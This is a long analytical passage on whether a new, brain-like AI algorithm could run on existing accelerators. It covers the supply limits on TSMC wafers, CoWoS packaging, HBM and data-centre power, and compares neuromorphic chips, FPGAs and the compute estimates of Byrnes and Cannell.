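Investors gave Etched only $5.4 million in June 2023, about 1 percent of the cost of a leading-edge chip, even though it was betting on transformers, which were six years old and already widespread. Sacra lists a further $120 million in June 2024 and $500 million in December 2025. The initial caution wasn't only about transformers, since none of the three founders had ever built a chip. But an unfamiliar algorithm from a start-up would probably meet at least as much doubt.

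A large company can act on weaker evidence because it doesn't have to commit the whole $500 million at once. Planning and architecture come first and need a small team, while masks and most of the verification come later. The company can keep testing the algorithm during the early months and cancel the chip if the results disappoint. AMD instead shared the risk by making almost half of the price of Taalas conditional.

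The company can also pay for better evidence by training larger networks on existing chips, but the hardware penalty applies to these experiments too. If a convincing test would cost $10 million on suitable chips, a penalty of 10 raises it to $100 million, which is easy to justify when the possible saving is $20 billion. A penalty of 1,000 raises it to $10 billion, which is too much to spend on a test. So weak evidence is most likely to delay a chip when the algorithm fits existing hardware very badly. A small test chip could measure how much time and energy each operation would take, but it couldn't show whether the method still works in a large network.

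## From the first working chips to a large fleet

A company that chooses the right algorithm and gets a working chip for it will have only a few racks at first. It may need hundreds of thousands of chips, and the factories that could make them are already busy with GPUs. OpenAI, for example, expects to get most of its Jalapeño chips about a year after the first ones go into service.

A typical accelerator needs a logic chip from an advanced factory, HBM, packaging that joins the two, and a data centre with enough power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced wafers. Memory and packaging therefore limited production more than wafers did that year.

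### Wafers

TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for making chips at 5 nanometres and below. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers by an estimated price of $20,000 each, which gives about 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. TSMC has since raised its monthly target to 165,000 (Zeng, 2026, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*).

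Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips used 12 percent of advanced wafers may be too low. *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Morgan Stanley projection that AI processors would use 688,000 wafers that year, about a fifth of Epoch AI's total for advanced wafers. By either figure, most advanced wafers still went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI companies had room to take a larger share.

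Spare manufacturing capacity at 3 nanometres is shrinking because AI chips are moving there from 4 nanometres before most phone and PC processors have left for 2 nanometres (TrendForce, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, 2026). In October 2026, TSMC said that supply would be even tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026). TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year.

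TSMC is building more 3-nanometre factories. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that one in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A factory in Japan and a second new one in Tainan should follow in 2028. TSMC announced the second Tainan factory in October 2026, 15 to 20 months before its planned start, even though TSMC already had the process and the customers. A company that discovers a shortage of manufacturing capacity when its chip is ready therefore can't fix it quickly by paying for a new factory.

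Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC. It has a $16.5 billion contract with the carmaker Tesla and makes Nvidia's Groq 3, according to Zeng. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes about five years to choose a manufacturing technology, try it with test chips and reach high volume. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but TrendForce also notes that companies finish most designs one to three years before production, so few can change manufacturer at short notice. A company starting a new chip can choose Samsung at the outset because it has no old design to move.

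### Packaging

Nearly all high-end accelerators use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's method of mounting logic chips and HBM on a shared silicon base. In July 2026 Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

Packaging capacity has nevertheless grown much faster than wafer capacity. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a forecast of 90,000–110,000, Zeng reports a target of 125,000, and TrendForce (2026) relays an estimate of 120,000–140,000, plus 50,000–60,000 from other packaging companies. TrendForce expects the packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent in June to 10 percent by the end of the year. If it does, wafer supply may soon be a tighter limit than packaging.

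Newcomers will still find much of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity taken. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the output, according to a DigiTimes report cited by Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Broadcom and AMD had the next-largest shares.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and reached $11.2 billion in the last quarter. Some of that growth came from newer, more expensive memory, so the number of stacks grew less than sales did.

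HBM is also the largest part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI found that its share of the same four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. In July Wei mentioned a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent. TSMC's own was 67.7 percent. A margin as high as the memory company's suggests that buyers are bidding up the price of memory.

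A chip designer can't postpone buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the memory has to be there when packaging begins, about eight weeks before the finished chip ships. According to TrendForce, Nvidia secured its HBM early, along with wafers, packaging and the special glass cloth used in circuit boards.

### Power

A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips because servers, networks and cooling also use power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts.

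Shan and colleagues consider power a tighter limit for OpenAI than money or floor space. Grid connections often take longer than constructing the building or making the chips, so some operators install gas turbines on the site. TSMC is more optimistic. After its staff inspected American data centres and their power supplies, it concluded that demand for chips would exceed supply even after allowing for power and finance. TSMC has a financial interest in that conclusion, but both accounts could be correct, since one company may lack power while another has sites waiting for chips.

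Power is also the easiest of these limits for a new chip to get around. If the new chip does more useful work per watt, its owner can switch off old GPUs and use their power for the new chips, although the racks and cooling may need changes. Switching off old GPUs doesn't provide wafers or memory for new chips.

### What a different design could avoid

Using an older process would avoid the competition for 3-nanometre wafers. Wei said that demand for mature processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas, such as power-management chips and image sensors. Using a process that is only slightly older would help less, because TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

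The drawback is higher power use. TSMC expects its next full process generation, A14, to use 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed. If earlier generations brought similar savings, a chip made two generations behind the leading edge would need 1.8 to 2 times as much power for the same work (1 ÷ 0.75² and 1 ÷ 0.7²). That would make it a poor choice for a company short of power. But if existing chips have a hardware penalty of 10, running the algorithm on the new chip would still cost a fifth as much as on existing chips, even if its total cost doubled along with the power.

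Replacing HBM with on-chip memory, as Groq and Cerebras do, avoids the memory shortage and most of the packaging shortage, but holding a large network then takes far more silicon. Matching the HBM capacity of one Jalapeño would take 432 Groq 3 chips or five Cerebras wafers, while an ordinary wafer fits about 60 chips of Jalapeño's size. On-chip memory makes the most sense for small networks or for algorithms that use each weight only once per fetch.

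Designers who need HBM can look for alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Intel has a competing method called EMIB, and the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor have taken on work that TSMC couldn't handle. Wei welcomed the competition, since more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

### How many chips a year of production yields

Suppose a new chip resembles Jalapeño, with one 840-square-millimetre piece of 3-nanometre silicon, 216 gigabytes of HBM and a rated power of 700 watts. A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer is

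chips per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S),

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of a chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. With a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 84 − 23 = 61.

If 70 percent of them work, counting those in which engineers can switch off a faulty part, 43 remain. If packaging ruins three more, that leaves 40 finished chips. The table shows a year of steady production at 1 percent and 5 percent of TSMC's target of 165,000 wafers a month.

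| | 1% of wafers | 5% of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 1,650 | 8,250 |
| Finished chips after a year | 792,000 | 3.96 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 554 MW | 2,770 MW |
| Power of the data centres | 1,100 MW | 5,500 MW |
| Share of the CoWoS target (125,000 wafers a month) | 2% | 11% |
| Share of HBM sales at the late-2025 rate | 6% | 31% |
| H100 equivalents | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
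| Share of accelerator output at the late-2025 rate | 7% | 37% |

The packaging row assumes 25 silicon bases per CoWoS wafer, each twice the area of the logic chip, and the memory row assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. H100 equivalents compare chips by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and Jalapeño counts as about 1.7 H100s. The last row uses shipments from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which total 4.5 million H100 equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 18 million a year. Output has grown since then, so the real shares would be smaller.

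Memory is the hardest part to get in both cases. A company could plausibly obtain 6 percent of the world's HBM, but 31 percent would mean taking a lot of it from existing buyers. The totals assume full production from the first month. If production rose evenly from zero to the full rate over the year, the company would have half as many chips. At the defect rate used earlier for Cerebras's wafer, only about 43 percent of the chips might work if engineers couldn't rescue any faulty ones, and the fleet would be about 40 percent smaller.

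H100 equivalents understate what the fleet could do for the new algorithm. The larger the hardware penalty, the fewer new chips are needed to exceed the existing chips' capacity for it. Suppose the penalty is 10, and existing and new chips cost the same per H100 equivalent. The 1 percent case would then provide as much capacity for the algorithm as 13 million H100s, nearly equal to the world's whole stock in January 2026. With a penalty of 2, the same fleet would match fewer than 3 million H100s, and most of the potential capacity for the algorithm would still be in old chips.

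### Google's growth and Microsoft's delay

According to Voronoi, Google's custom chip programme shipped the equivalent of 976,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of the total. If all the chips were TPU v7s, each worth 2.3 H100s, that would be about 420,000 chips in three months, compared with a little over 100,000 first-generation TPUs in total. Amazon's chips, mainly its Trainium accelerators, came to 221,000 H100 equivalents, although Epoch AI is less sure of its estimates for Amazon than for any other designer.

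Growth should continue now that Google also sells TPUs to other companies. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, plans to supply the AI company Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of chips in 2026 and 3 gigawatts by 2027, according to NAND Research (2026). These are probably TPUs, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as an outside TPU customer from 2026. One gigawatt is roughly the 1 percent case in the table.

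Google had been making TPUs for a decade, yet TrendForce reports that delays in securing important components still limited its growth. Google had money, a proven chip and plenty of work for it, so even together these don't guarantee enough parts.

Microsoft had trouble at an earlier stage. In June 2025 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that its next Maia accelerator would reach mass production at least six months late, in 2026 instead of 2025. The reported causes were unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover, rather than a lack of factory capacity. Microsoft introduced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta still have far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon.

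### Whether a clear winner could outbid everyone

A company with a much better algorithm could afford to pay far more than usual for capacity. At $20,000 a wafer and 40 finished chips per wafer, the silicon for each chip costs $500, while its HBM costs about $3,200 at the price assumed above. Paying four times the usual price for wafers would add $1,500 per chip, or $1.2 billion a year in the 1 percent case. In the earlier example, the company with a $10 billion computing bill expected to save $6.7 billion a year, which is more than five times that added cost.

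But TSMC doesn't sell its wafers by auction. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it. Zeng reports an increase of a little over 5 percent for 2026. TSMC divides its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators in consultation with customers, and Wei insists in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that it doesn't "play favorites". This policy could change, as *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that by October TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

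A newcomer would also have to convince TSMC that it needs the chips. TSMC reduces its customers' forecasts when it plans capacity, because each customer may honestly expect to win business that only one of them can get. As Wei put it, "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also checks that data centres will be ready, so that chips don't end up in storage. A start-up with an unfamiliar algorithm would have little evidence of future demand or of data centres ready for its chips.

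Outbidding other buyers should work better for memory, where prices have risen much more. But memory makers have promised part of their output to earlier customers, and a high bid may only secure a place in next year's production.

Existing supply contracts would be much less of an obstacle if the company holding them wanted to make the new chip. Nvidia could use wafers, packaging and memory it had reserved for GPUs, as long as the new chip used the same processes and parts. Google could do the same with some of its TPU capacity. An inventor with no reserved capacity could license the algorithm to one of these companies, much as Groq licensed its chip technology to Nvidia. A successful algorithm might also free up capacity by reducing demand for GPUs, but only after buyers trusted it enough to cancel orders.

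Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced technology abroad, can block sales of a chip even when its maker has all the parts. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 GPUs in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once it got export approval. Measured by peak speed, which is the same for an H200 and an H100, this stock was about 15 percent of a quarter's worldwide shipments. An American company that used a new chip at home would avoid this problem, but one that relied on foreign sales might not.

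A Chinese company would have more difficulty because US rules also stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, shipped 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total. If a Chinese laboratory invented the algorithm, the penalty could therefore last longer in China than in the United States, even with an equally good design.

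An American company that already buys chips on a large scale could probably reach the 1 percent case within about a year of first service. Reaching 5 percent could take two or three years unless the company reserved capacity before its chip worked. If it reserved wafers and memory when it started the design, its suppliers could expand while its engineers worked. But it would be committing billions of dollars to an algorithm that might not last, so it would need better odds of success before it started.

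## How badly a brain-like algorithm could fit existing chips, and what could run it meanwhile

The shortage of new chips matters less if an algorithm runs acceptably on the ones companies already own. No published brain-like algorithm rivals today's language models, so nobody can measure how inefficiently existing chips would run one. But most proposals copy some of the same features of the brain, and it is possible to estimate how much efficiency an existing chip would lose to each feature.

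Neurons in the brain send short electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another through connections called synapses. Spikes are rare and irregular, each step of the brain's activity depends on the step before, and synapses keep changing throughout life, mostly in response to nearby activity. Today's accelerators are instead suited to full tables of numbers, many independent calculations at once, and weights that stay the same while thousands of people use them.

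### When every copy has its own weights

If each copy of a network learns from its own experience, the copies soon have different weights, so the chip can no longer fetch each weight once and use it for a whole batch of users.

OpenAI's Jalapeño would use only about 0.5 percent of its arithmetic capacity if it used each 4-bit weight just once every time it loaded it from memory. According to Shan and colleagues, the chip's second stepping can perform 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about four times its 8-bit speed, and its memory delivers 15.4 trillion bytes a second. The chip therefore has to perform about 870 operations per byte to use its full capacity. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and using it once requires one multiplication and one addition, so the chip would perform only 4 operations per byte.

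Learning adds memory traffic, because the chip has to write each changed weight back. Four bits are too few for most learning rules, because a small correction is usually rounded away. Some rules also need an eligibility trace, a record of each connection's recent activity, so that a reward can strengthen connections that were active a few seconds earlier.

| What the chip does for each connection | Bytes moved | Operations | Operations per byte | Share of 4-bit peak | Connections per second |
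|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a 4-bit weight | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.46% | 31 trillion |
| Reads and rewrites a 4-bit weight | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.46% | 15 trillion |
| Reads and rewrites a 16-bit weight | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.11% | 3.9 trillion |
| The same, with a 16-bit trace | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.09% | 1.9 trillion |

The last column is the best guide to the slowdown. Rewriting a 4-bit weight halves the number of connections the chip can process, but the share of its arithmetic in use stays the same because the update adds operations as well as traffic. With 16-bit weights and traces, the chip processes only a sixteenth as many connections as when it just reads 4-bit weights.

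The copies may not have to differ everywhere. Suppose a fraction d of the weights is different in each copy and a batch of B copies shares the rest. If the chip only reads 4-bit weights, then

operations per byte = 4 ÷ (d + (1 − d)/B).

With 300 copies and a tenth of the weights differing between them, this gives 39 operations per byte, or 4.5 percent of peak speed. If only one weight in a hundred differs, it gives about 300, or 35 percent. So an algorithm that keeps new learning in a small part of the network, and occasionally merges it into the shared part, could run reasonably well on existing chips. Nobody knows yet whether it would learn as well under that restriction.

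On-chip memory also helps. If a fraction h of the weight traffic stays on the chip, HBM supplies only the rest, and the operations per byte of HBM traffic rise to 4/(1 − h). Keeping 90 percent of the traffic on the chip would raise the busy share to about 4.6 percent. Full speed would require keeping 99.5 percent there, which is realistic only for a small network or for an algorithm that uses the same weights many times before moving on to others.

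Cerebras's wafer, which keeps all its weights in on-chip memory, gives a rough idea of how much a better-suited chip could gain. It has about 1,360 times Jalapeño's memory bandwidth and about 55 times its silicon area, so its bandwidth per square millimetre is roughly 25 times as high. For a small network, the penalty for using a chip like Jalapeño might therefore be a factor of around 25, far less than the 200 estimated from idle arithmetic capacity. For a large network it would be even lower, because 55 Jalapeños hold 270 times as much data as one wafer. Cerebras already sells the wafer, so the owner of a small network could avoid much of this penalty without designing a chip.

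### Rare spikes

Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no connection, and most neurons aren't firing at any given moment. In an algorithm that worked the same way, nearly all the connection weights and neuron activities would be zero, and a GPU's matrix units would still multiply all those zeros.

One estimate of the waste comes from a reader's comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), a post about how much computing a human-level AI would need. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each carries perhaps one spike a second on average, or 100 trillion events a second. The commenter assumes that a GPU would have to store at least nine missing connections for every real one and recalculate all of them, real and missing, 100 times a second to catch each spike on time. That makes 100,000 trillion operations a second, a thousand times the number of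 real events. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) puts the ratio at perhaps 100. Nvidia's 2:4 sparsity could recover a factor of two at most.

Better software can avoid a lot of this. A program can store each neuron's outgoing connections together and read them only when that neuron fires. But the signals then go to scattered addresses, which GPUs handle slowly, and the matrix units go unused. Developers at the Thousand Brains Project, which builds AI modelled on the brain's cortex, chose ordinary CPUs instead. In the forum thread *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins*, one of them explains that GPUs suit conventional networks but not designs that need only a tiny subset of the weights for each input. The project was also looking for partners developing more suitable hardware.

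### One step at a time

A GPU training a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, because the text already exists and no position has to wait for the result of an earlier one. A brain-like network usually feeds its own activity back into itself, so it has to finish each step before it can begin the next. Developers can still run work in parallel by applying the same weights at many places in an image, though this suits vision better than abstract thought. They can also run many copies of the network at once, but this works only if the copies have the same weights.

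This is a bigger problem for training than for use. A network that controls a robot at human speed can run in real time, but developers don't want to spend 30 years training it. If they wanted to give it 30 years of experience in a month, with 100 steps for every second of experience, each step could last only 28 microseconds. Jalapeño can read about 430 megabytes in that time, so a network with 100 gigabytes of weights would need more than 230 chips, and they would have to exchange results before every step.

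Delays that are normally too short to notice would then take up much of the time. Shan and colleagues mention several on GPUs, including the time to start a kernel and to synchronize parts of the chip. OpenAI reduces these delays on Jalapeño with a "gigakernel", a single large program that repeats on the chip without waiting for the CPU to start each step. That approach would also suit a sequential brain-like algorithm.

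### Local learning rules are easier

Backpropagation carries error signals backward through every layer. A local rule changes each connection using only signals available nearby, sometimes with a general signal such as reward. The simplest version, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together:

change in weight = learning rate × activity of sender × activity of receiver.

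A local learning rule can still make use of a GPU's strength in matrix multiplication. If a batch of inputs shares the same weights, the program can use a matrix multiplication to add up the weight changes from all of them. A local rule can also save memory, because the chip doesn't have to keep each layer's results until an error signal returns.

A local learning rule is harder to run on existing chips when the network has to learn from each input before it sees the next, or when the change to a connection depends on the exact timing of spikes. Timing rules use exponentials and comparisons, which run on a chip's slower general circuits. They also require looking up connections from either end, and a program that stores connections by sender can't quickly find all those leading into a neuron that has just fired. Programmers of SpiNNaker, a brain-simulation machine, worked around this by postponing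 the update until the sender fired again, when its list was in fast memory anyway. A local rule on its own is therefore a weak reason to build a new chip, but it makes separate weights and rare spikes harder to handle efficiently.

### Kernels, new chips and new devices

The wait depends mostly on how much has to be new. Better kernels can take weeks or months, a new chip on an ordinary manufacturing process typically takes about three years, and a new kind of memory device can take decades.

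| Feature of the algorithm | What better kernels can do | What a new chip on a standard process can do | What a new device might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights in each copy | Share most weights and store only the differences | Put much more memory beside the arithmetic | Multiply inside the memory |
| Rare spikes | Read only the connections of active neurons | Start work when a signal arrives and skip everything else | Little |
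| Sequential steps | Combine many steps into one program | Shorten the paths between cores and chips | Little |
| Local learning rules | Add up changes and apply them together | Put update circuits beside the weights | Let each memory cell adjust its own strength |

Kernels alone can let a GPU simulate a network too large for its memory. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a University of Sussex simulation of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single desktop GPU. At four bytes each, the synapses would have filled 97 gigabytes, about four times the GPU's memory. The program avoided storing them by regenerating a neuron's connections from a formula whenever the neuron fired, and it finished in 35 percent less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. This works only if a formula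 can reproduce the connections, so a network that has learned something still has to store what it learned.

Nothing in the table's third column requires unproven technology. Cerebras's cores already start work when a signal arrives, and Groq's chips store weights on the chip. A company could use a special chip only for learning and GPUs for the rest. But OpenAI argues against such mixed fleets because the balance between kinds of work changes and idle accelerators still draw power, according to ServeTheHome's report on OpenAI's Hot Chips presentation.

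New devices are a way to stop moving weights at all. Rager and Webster, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, explain that in-memory computing gets around the data transfer between memory and processor that limits ordinary machines. In the analogue version, each memory cell conducts electricity more or less well according to the weight it stores. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and the current in each column is

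current = sum of (voltage × conductance).

That is one output of a matrix multiplication, and the chip gets it without reading any weights.

Two devices that can store weights this way have long histories. One is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Leon Chua proposed it in 1971, and HP announced a working device in 2008. In 2011 Stan Williams, who led the work, expected to have a rival to flash memory on sale within 18 months. No such product appeared, and the prototype of the planned memristor computer that HP's successor company showed in 2017 used ordinary memory.

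Phase-change memory stores data by melting and cooling a glassy material. Gordon Moore of Intel and two engineers from another company described a 256-bit chip in 1970. A few companies sold small quantities from about 2008. Intel made the first large commercial attempt with its Optane products in 2017, but abandoned them in 2022. The material worked, but ordinary memory and flash had become so cheap that Optane couldn't sell in large enough volumes.

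IBM researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had put 35 million phase-change cells on a 14-nanometre chip and used five such chips to run a speech recognition network with 45 million weights, which they had trained elsewhere. Learning on the chip would be harder, because the cells change in uneven steps and wear out. A weight that changes ten times a second changes about 315 million times a year, and phase-change cells typically survive between a million and a billion writes. If an algorithm needed such a device, a suitable chip might take a very long time to arrive, but every feature in the table has at least a partial remedy on a standard process.

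### Chips modelled on the brain

Several groups have already built neuromorphic chips, meaning chips whose structure imitates the brain's.

| Chip | Dates | Measured result | Learning on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2 | 2017 and 2021 | Over 1,000 times better than a CPU on one optimisation problem, in energy multiplied by time | Programmable local rules |
| University of Manchester's SpiNNaker | Construction from 2006, million-core machine in 2018 | Energy per synaptic event similar to a GPU's | Any rule that fits its small processors |
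| IBM's TrueNorth and NorthPole | 2014 and 2023 | NorthPole did 25 times as much image recognition per joule as a GPU on a similar process | None |

Loihi comes closest to the hardware a brain-like algorithm might need. Each of its 128 cores keeps neurons and synapses together in local memory and does nothing until a spike arrives. Programmers can write rules that change a synapse according to recent activity at its two ends, and Loihi 2 lets the rule include a third signal, such as reward. In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of results and found that conventional deep networks gained little or nothing on Loihi, while some networks with feedback, sparse activity and precise timing used orders of magnitude less time and energy than on ordinary processors. Most of these gains were on small problems, and none came from training anything like a language model.

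Loihi 2 is also small, with about 120 million synapses per chip. Intel delivered its largest system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1,152 of the chips and 128 billion synapses. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such systems, drawing 2 megawatts in total. Intel has treated the chips as research tools and has never made them in large numbers.

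SpiNNaker consists of a million simple mobile-phone processors and a network designed to carry huge numbers of tiny messages. The university says it cost £15 million and took 20 years to conceive and more than 10 to build. This timeline is a poor guide to how long a rich company would need, because £15 million is a few percent of the cost of designing one leading-edge chip.

Tests of SpiNNaker also show how much programming can change a comparison. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues used it to simulate a piece of cortex with about 80,000 neurons, and it ran 20 times slower than real time. The same year, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of Sussex ran the model on a single GPU at about half of real-time speed, using up to 14 times less energy. In 2019 the Manchester group reached real time on the same SpiNNaker chips by reorganising the work among their processors, and used about as much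 energy as a GPU. SpiNNaker dates from 2011 and uses a much older manufacturing process than the GPU, so a new version would do better. Even so, the GPU did surprisingly well on a task that seemed to suit it badly.

IBM's TrueNorth chip communicated in spikes, as neurons do. Its successor, NorthPole, uses ordinary low-precision arithmetic instead, but still places memory next to every processor. Its 224 megabytes of on-chip memory hold a whole image recognition network, so it never fetches weights from outside. IBM's large gains therefore seem to come from avoiding memory traffic, which doesn't require spikes. However, NorthPole can't learn, and larger networks need many chips.

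A company could not simply buy one of these designs and use it for a brain-like algorithm, because the chips that can learn are small or slow, and NorthPole, the fastest of the group at ordinary neural networks, can't learn. The projects are more useful as a source of tested circuits and experienced engineers, which could speed up the design of a larger chip.

### FPGAs as a stopgap

Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA in hours, so a company could run its algorithm on FPGAs during the ten months a factory typically takes to make a custom chip. The company would still have to write and verify RTL, but it wouldn't need masks or wafers, and it could correct a mistake without a respin.

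An FPGA's adjustable wiring takes up a lot of space and slows signals down. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto measured the effect in 2007 by building the same circuits as FPGAs and as ASICs on 90-nanometre processes. For circuits made only of general-purpose logic, the FPGA needed 35 times the area and about 14 times the power for switching, and it was three to four times slower. Modern FPGAs include ready-made multipliers and memories, which reduce the difference. These blocks lowered the area ratio to 18 in some of the tests, and Kuon and Rose estimated that a design that used them heavily could get below 5.

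Andrew Boutros and colleagues, also in Toronto, repeated the comparison in 2018 for three designs that run image recognition networks. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area of the ASIC versions on average and were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower, so an FPGA needs roughly 24 to 55 times as much silicon for the same work. A GPU with a hardware penalty of 10 would therefore be the better stopgap, and an FPGA makes sense only when the GPU's penalty is well above 24.

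Microsoft found such a case with Brainwave, a system it described in 2018 that ran recurrent networks on FPGAs one request at a time and kept the weights in on-chip memory. It ran large recurrent networks more than ten times as fast as the GPUs of the time. This workload combined two of the mismatches discussed here, because its steps were sequential and there was no batch of requests to share the weights. Google's TPU team, by contrast, had found GPUs better than FPGAs.

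The advantage is unlikely to extend to large networks. An FPGA has only tens of megabytes of on-chip memory, and even those with HBM typically move less than a trillion bytes a second, under a fifteenth of Jalapeño's bandwidth. A brain-like network with 100 gigabytes of changing weights would quickly hit that bandwidth limit. FPGAs are better suited to testing a new circuit on a small network, or helping design the ASIC, than to running the finished algorithm for millions of users.

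### Byrnes's case for a gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks it hardly matters how well the algorithm fits existing chips. He gave a 75 percent chance that a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU from 2022, could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that the algorithm is known and that people have spent a few years making it efficient.

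Byrnes starts from the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If each carries between 0.1 and 1 spike a second and each spike takes one operation to imitate, imitating the brain takes 10 to 100 trillion operations a second. An RTX 4090 can do 83 trillion. Byrnes considers the upper figure very conservative, because copying the brain's method should take far less work than simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. For this reason, he would reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number.

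Memory is the harder part of the argument. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in language models, estimated that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits, and multiplied by ten. An RTX 4090 can read about a trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. He also doubts that thinking requires reading all of it that often. People often fail to recall something until a friend gives them a hint, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment.

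In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes because some people have memorised thousands of books. He also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain has learned with the capacity it needs to learn. A learning system may have to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He kept his probabilities the same, partly because he guesses that tracking these hypotheses matters for less than 1 percent of spikes. But his case is weaker near the new limit, because 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory and the card could read that much only ten times a second.

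*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) goes further and guesses that one gaming GPU could train such a system from scratch. At 100 trillion operations a second, 20 years of human experience is about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take 24 years on an RTX 4090. The extra factor of 100 cuts that to about three months, so the claim that training would take a reasonable time depends heavily on a number Byrnes didn't justify.

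### Why others expect to need more hardware

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, agrees with Byrnes that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations a second but thinks GPUs are bad at that kind of operation. He says a high-end GPU can do 1,000 trillion dense operations a second but only about a trillion memory operations. In an earlier post, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he expected neuromorphic computing to be the next phase of chip development because it puts memory and arithmetic together.

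The commenter on Byrnes's post quantifies the same objection. If every operation needs a new byte from memory, the brain's 100 trillion operations a second require 100 trillion bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s. For one card to be enough, it would have to use each byte about 100 times. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many operations a GPU can perform on each byte it reads, and the two sides differ by a factor of 100.

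Byrnes expects that much reuse because a synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain needs a separate copy of the same information wherever it uses it. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small regions probably each learn to detect edges in their own part of the view, whereas a GPU can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Byrnes admits that he has no equally clear example for the rest of the cortex.

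The commenter replies that compact storage requires more computation. A small network can represent a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its weights to calculate a single point, while looking the point up in a larger table takes only a few steps. If the brain is more like the table, squeezing its knowledge into 10 gigabytes would greatly increase the number of operations. Byrnes answers with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He estimates that running it forward and backward once takes about 300 billion operations, while the language areas of the brain would do about 3,000 billion in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. The more compact system therefore seems to need fewer operations. The commenter puts the two counts much closer together and adds that the brain learns language from at least 100 times less data, which may be what the extra synapses are for.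 Neither can show that a GPT-3 calculation and a human thought accomplish the same amount.

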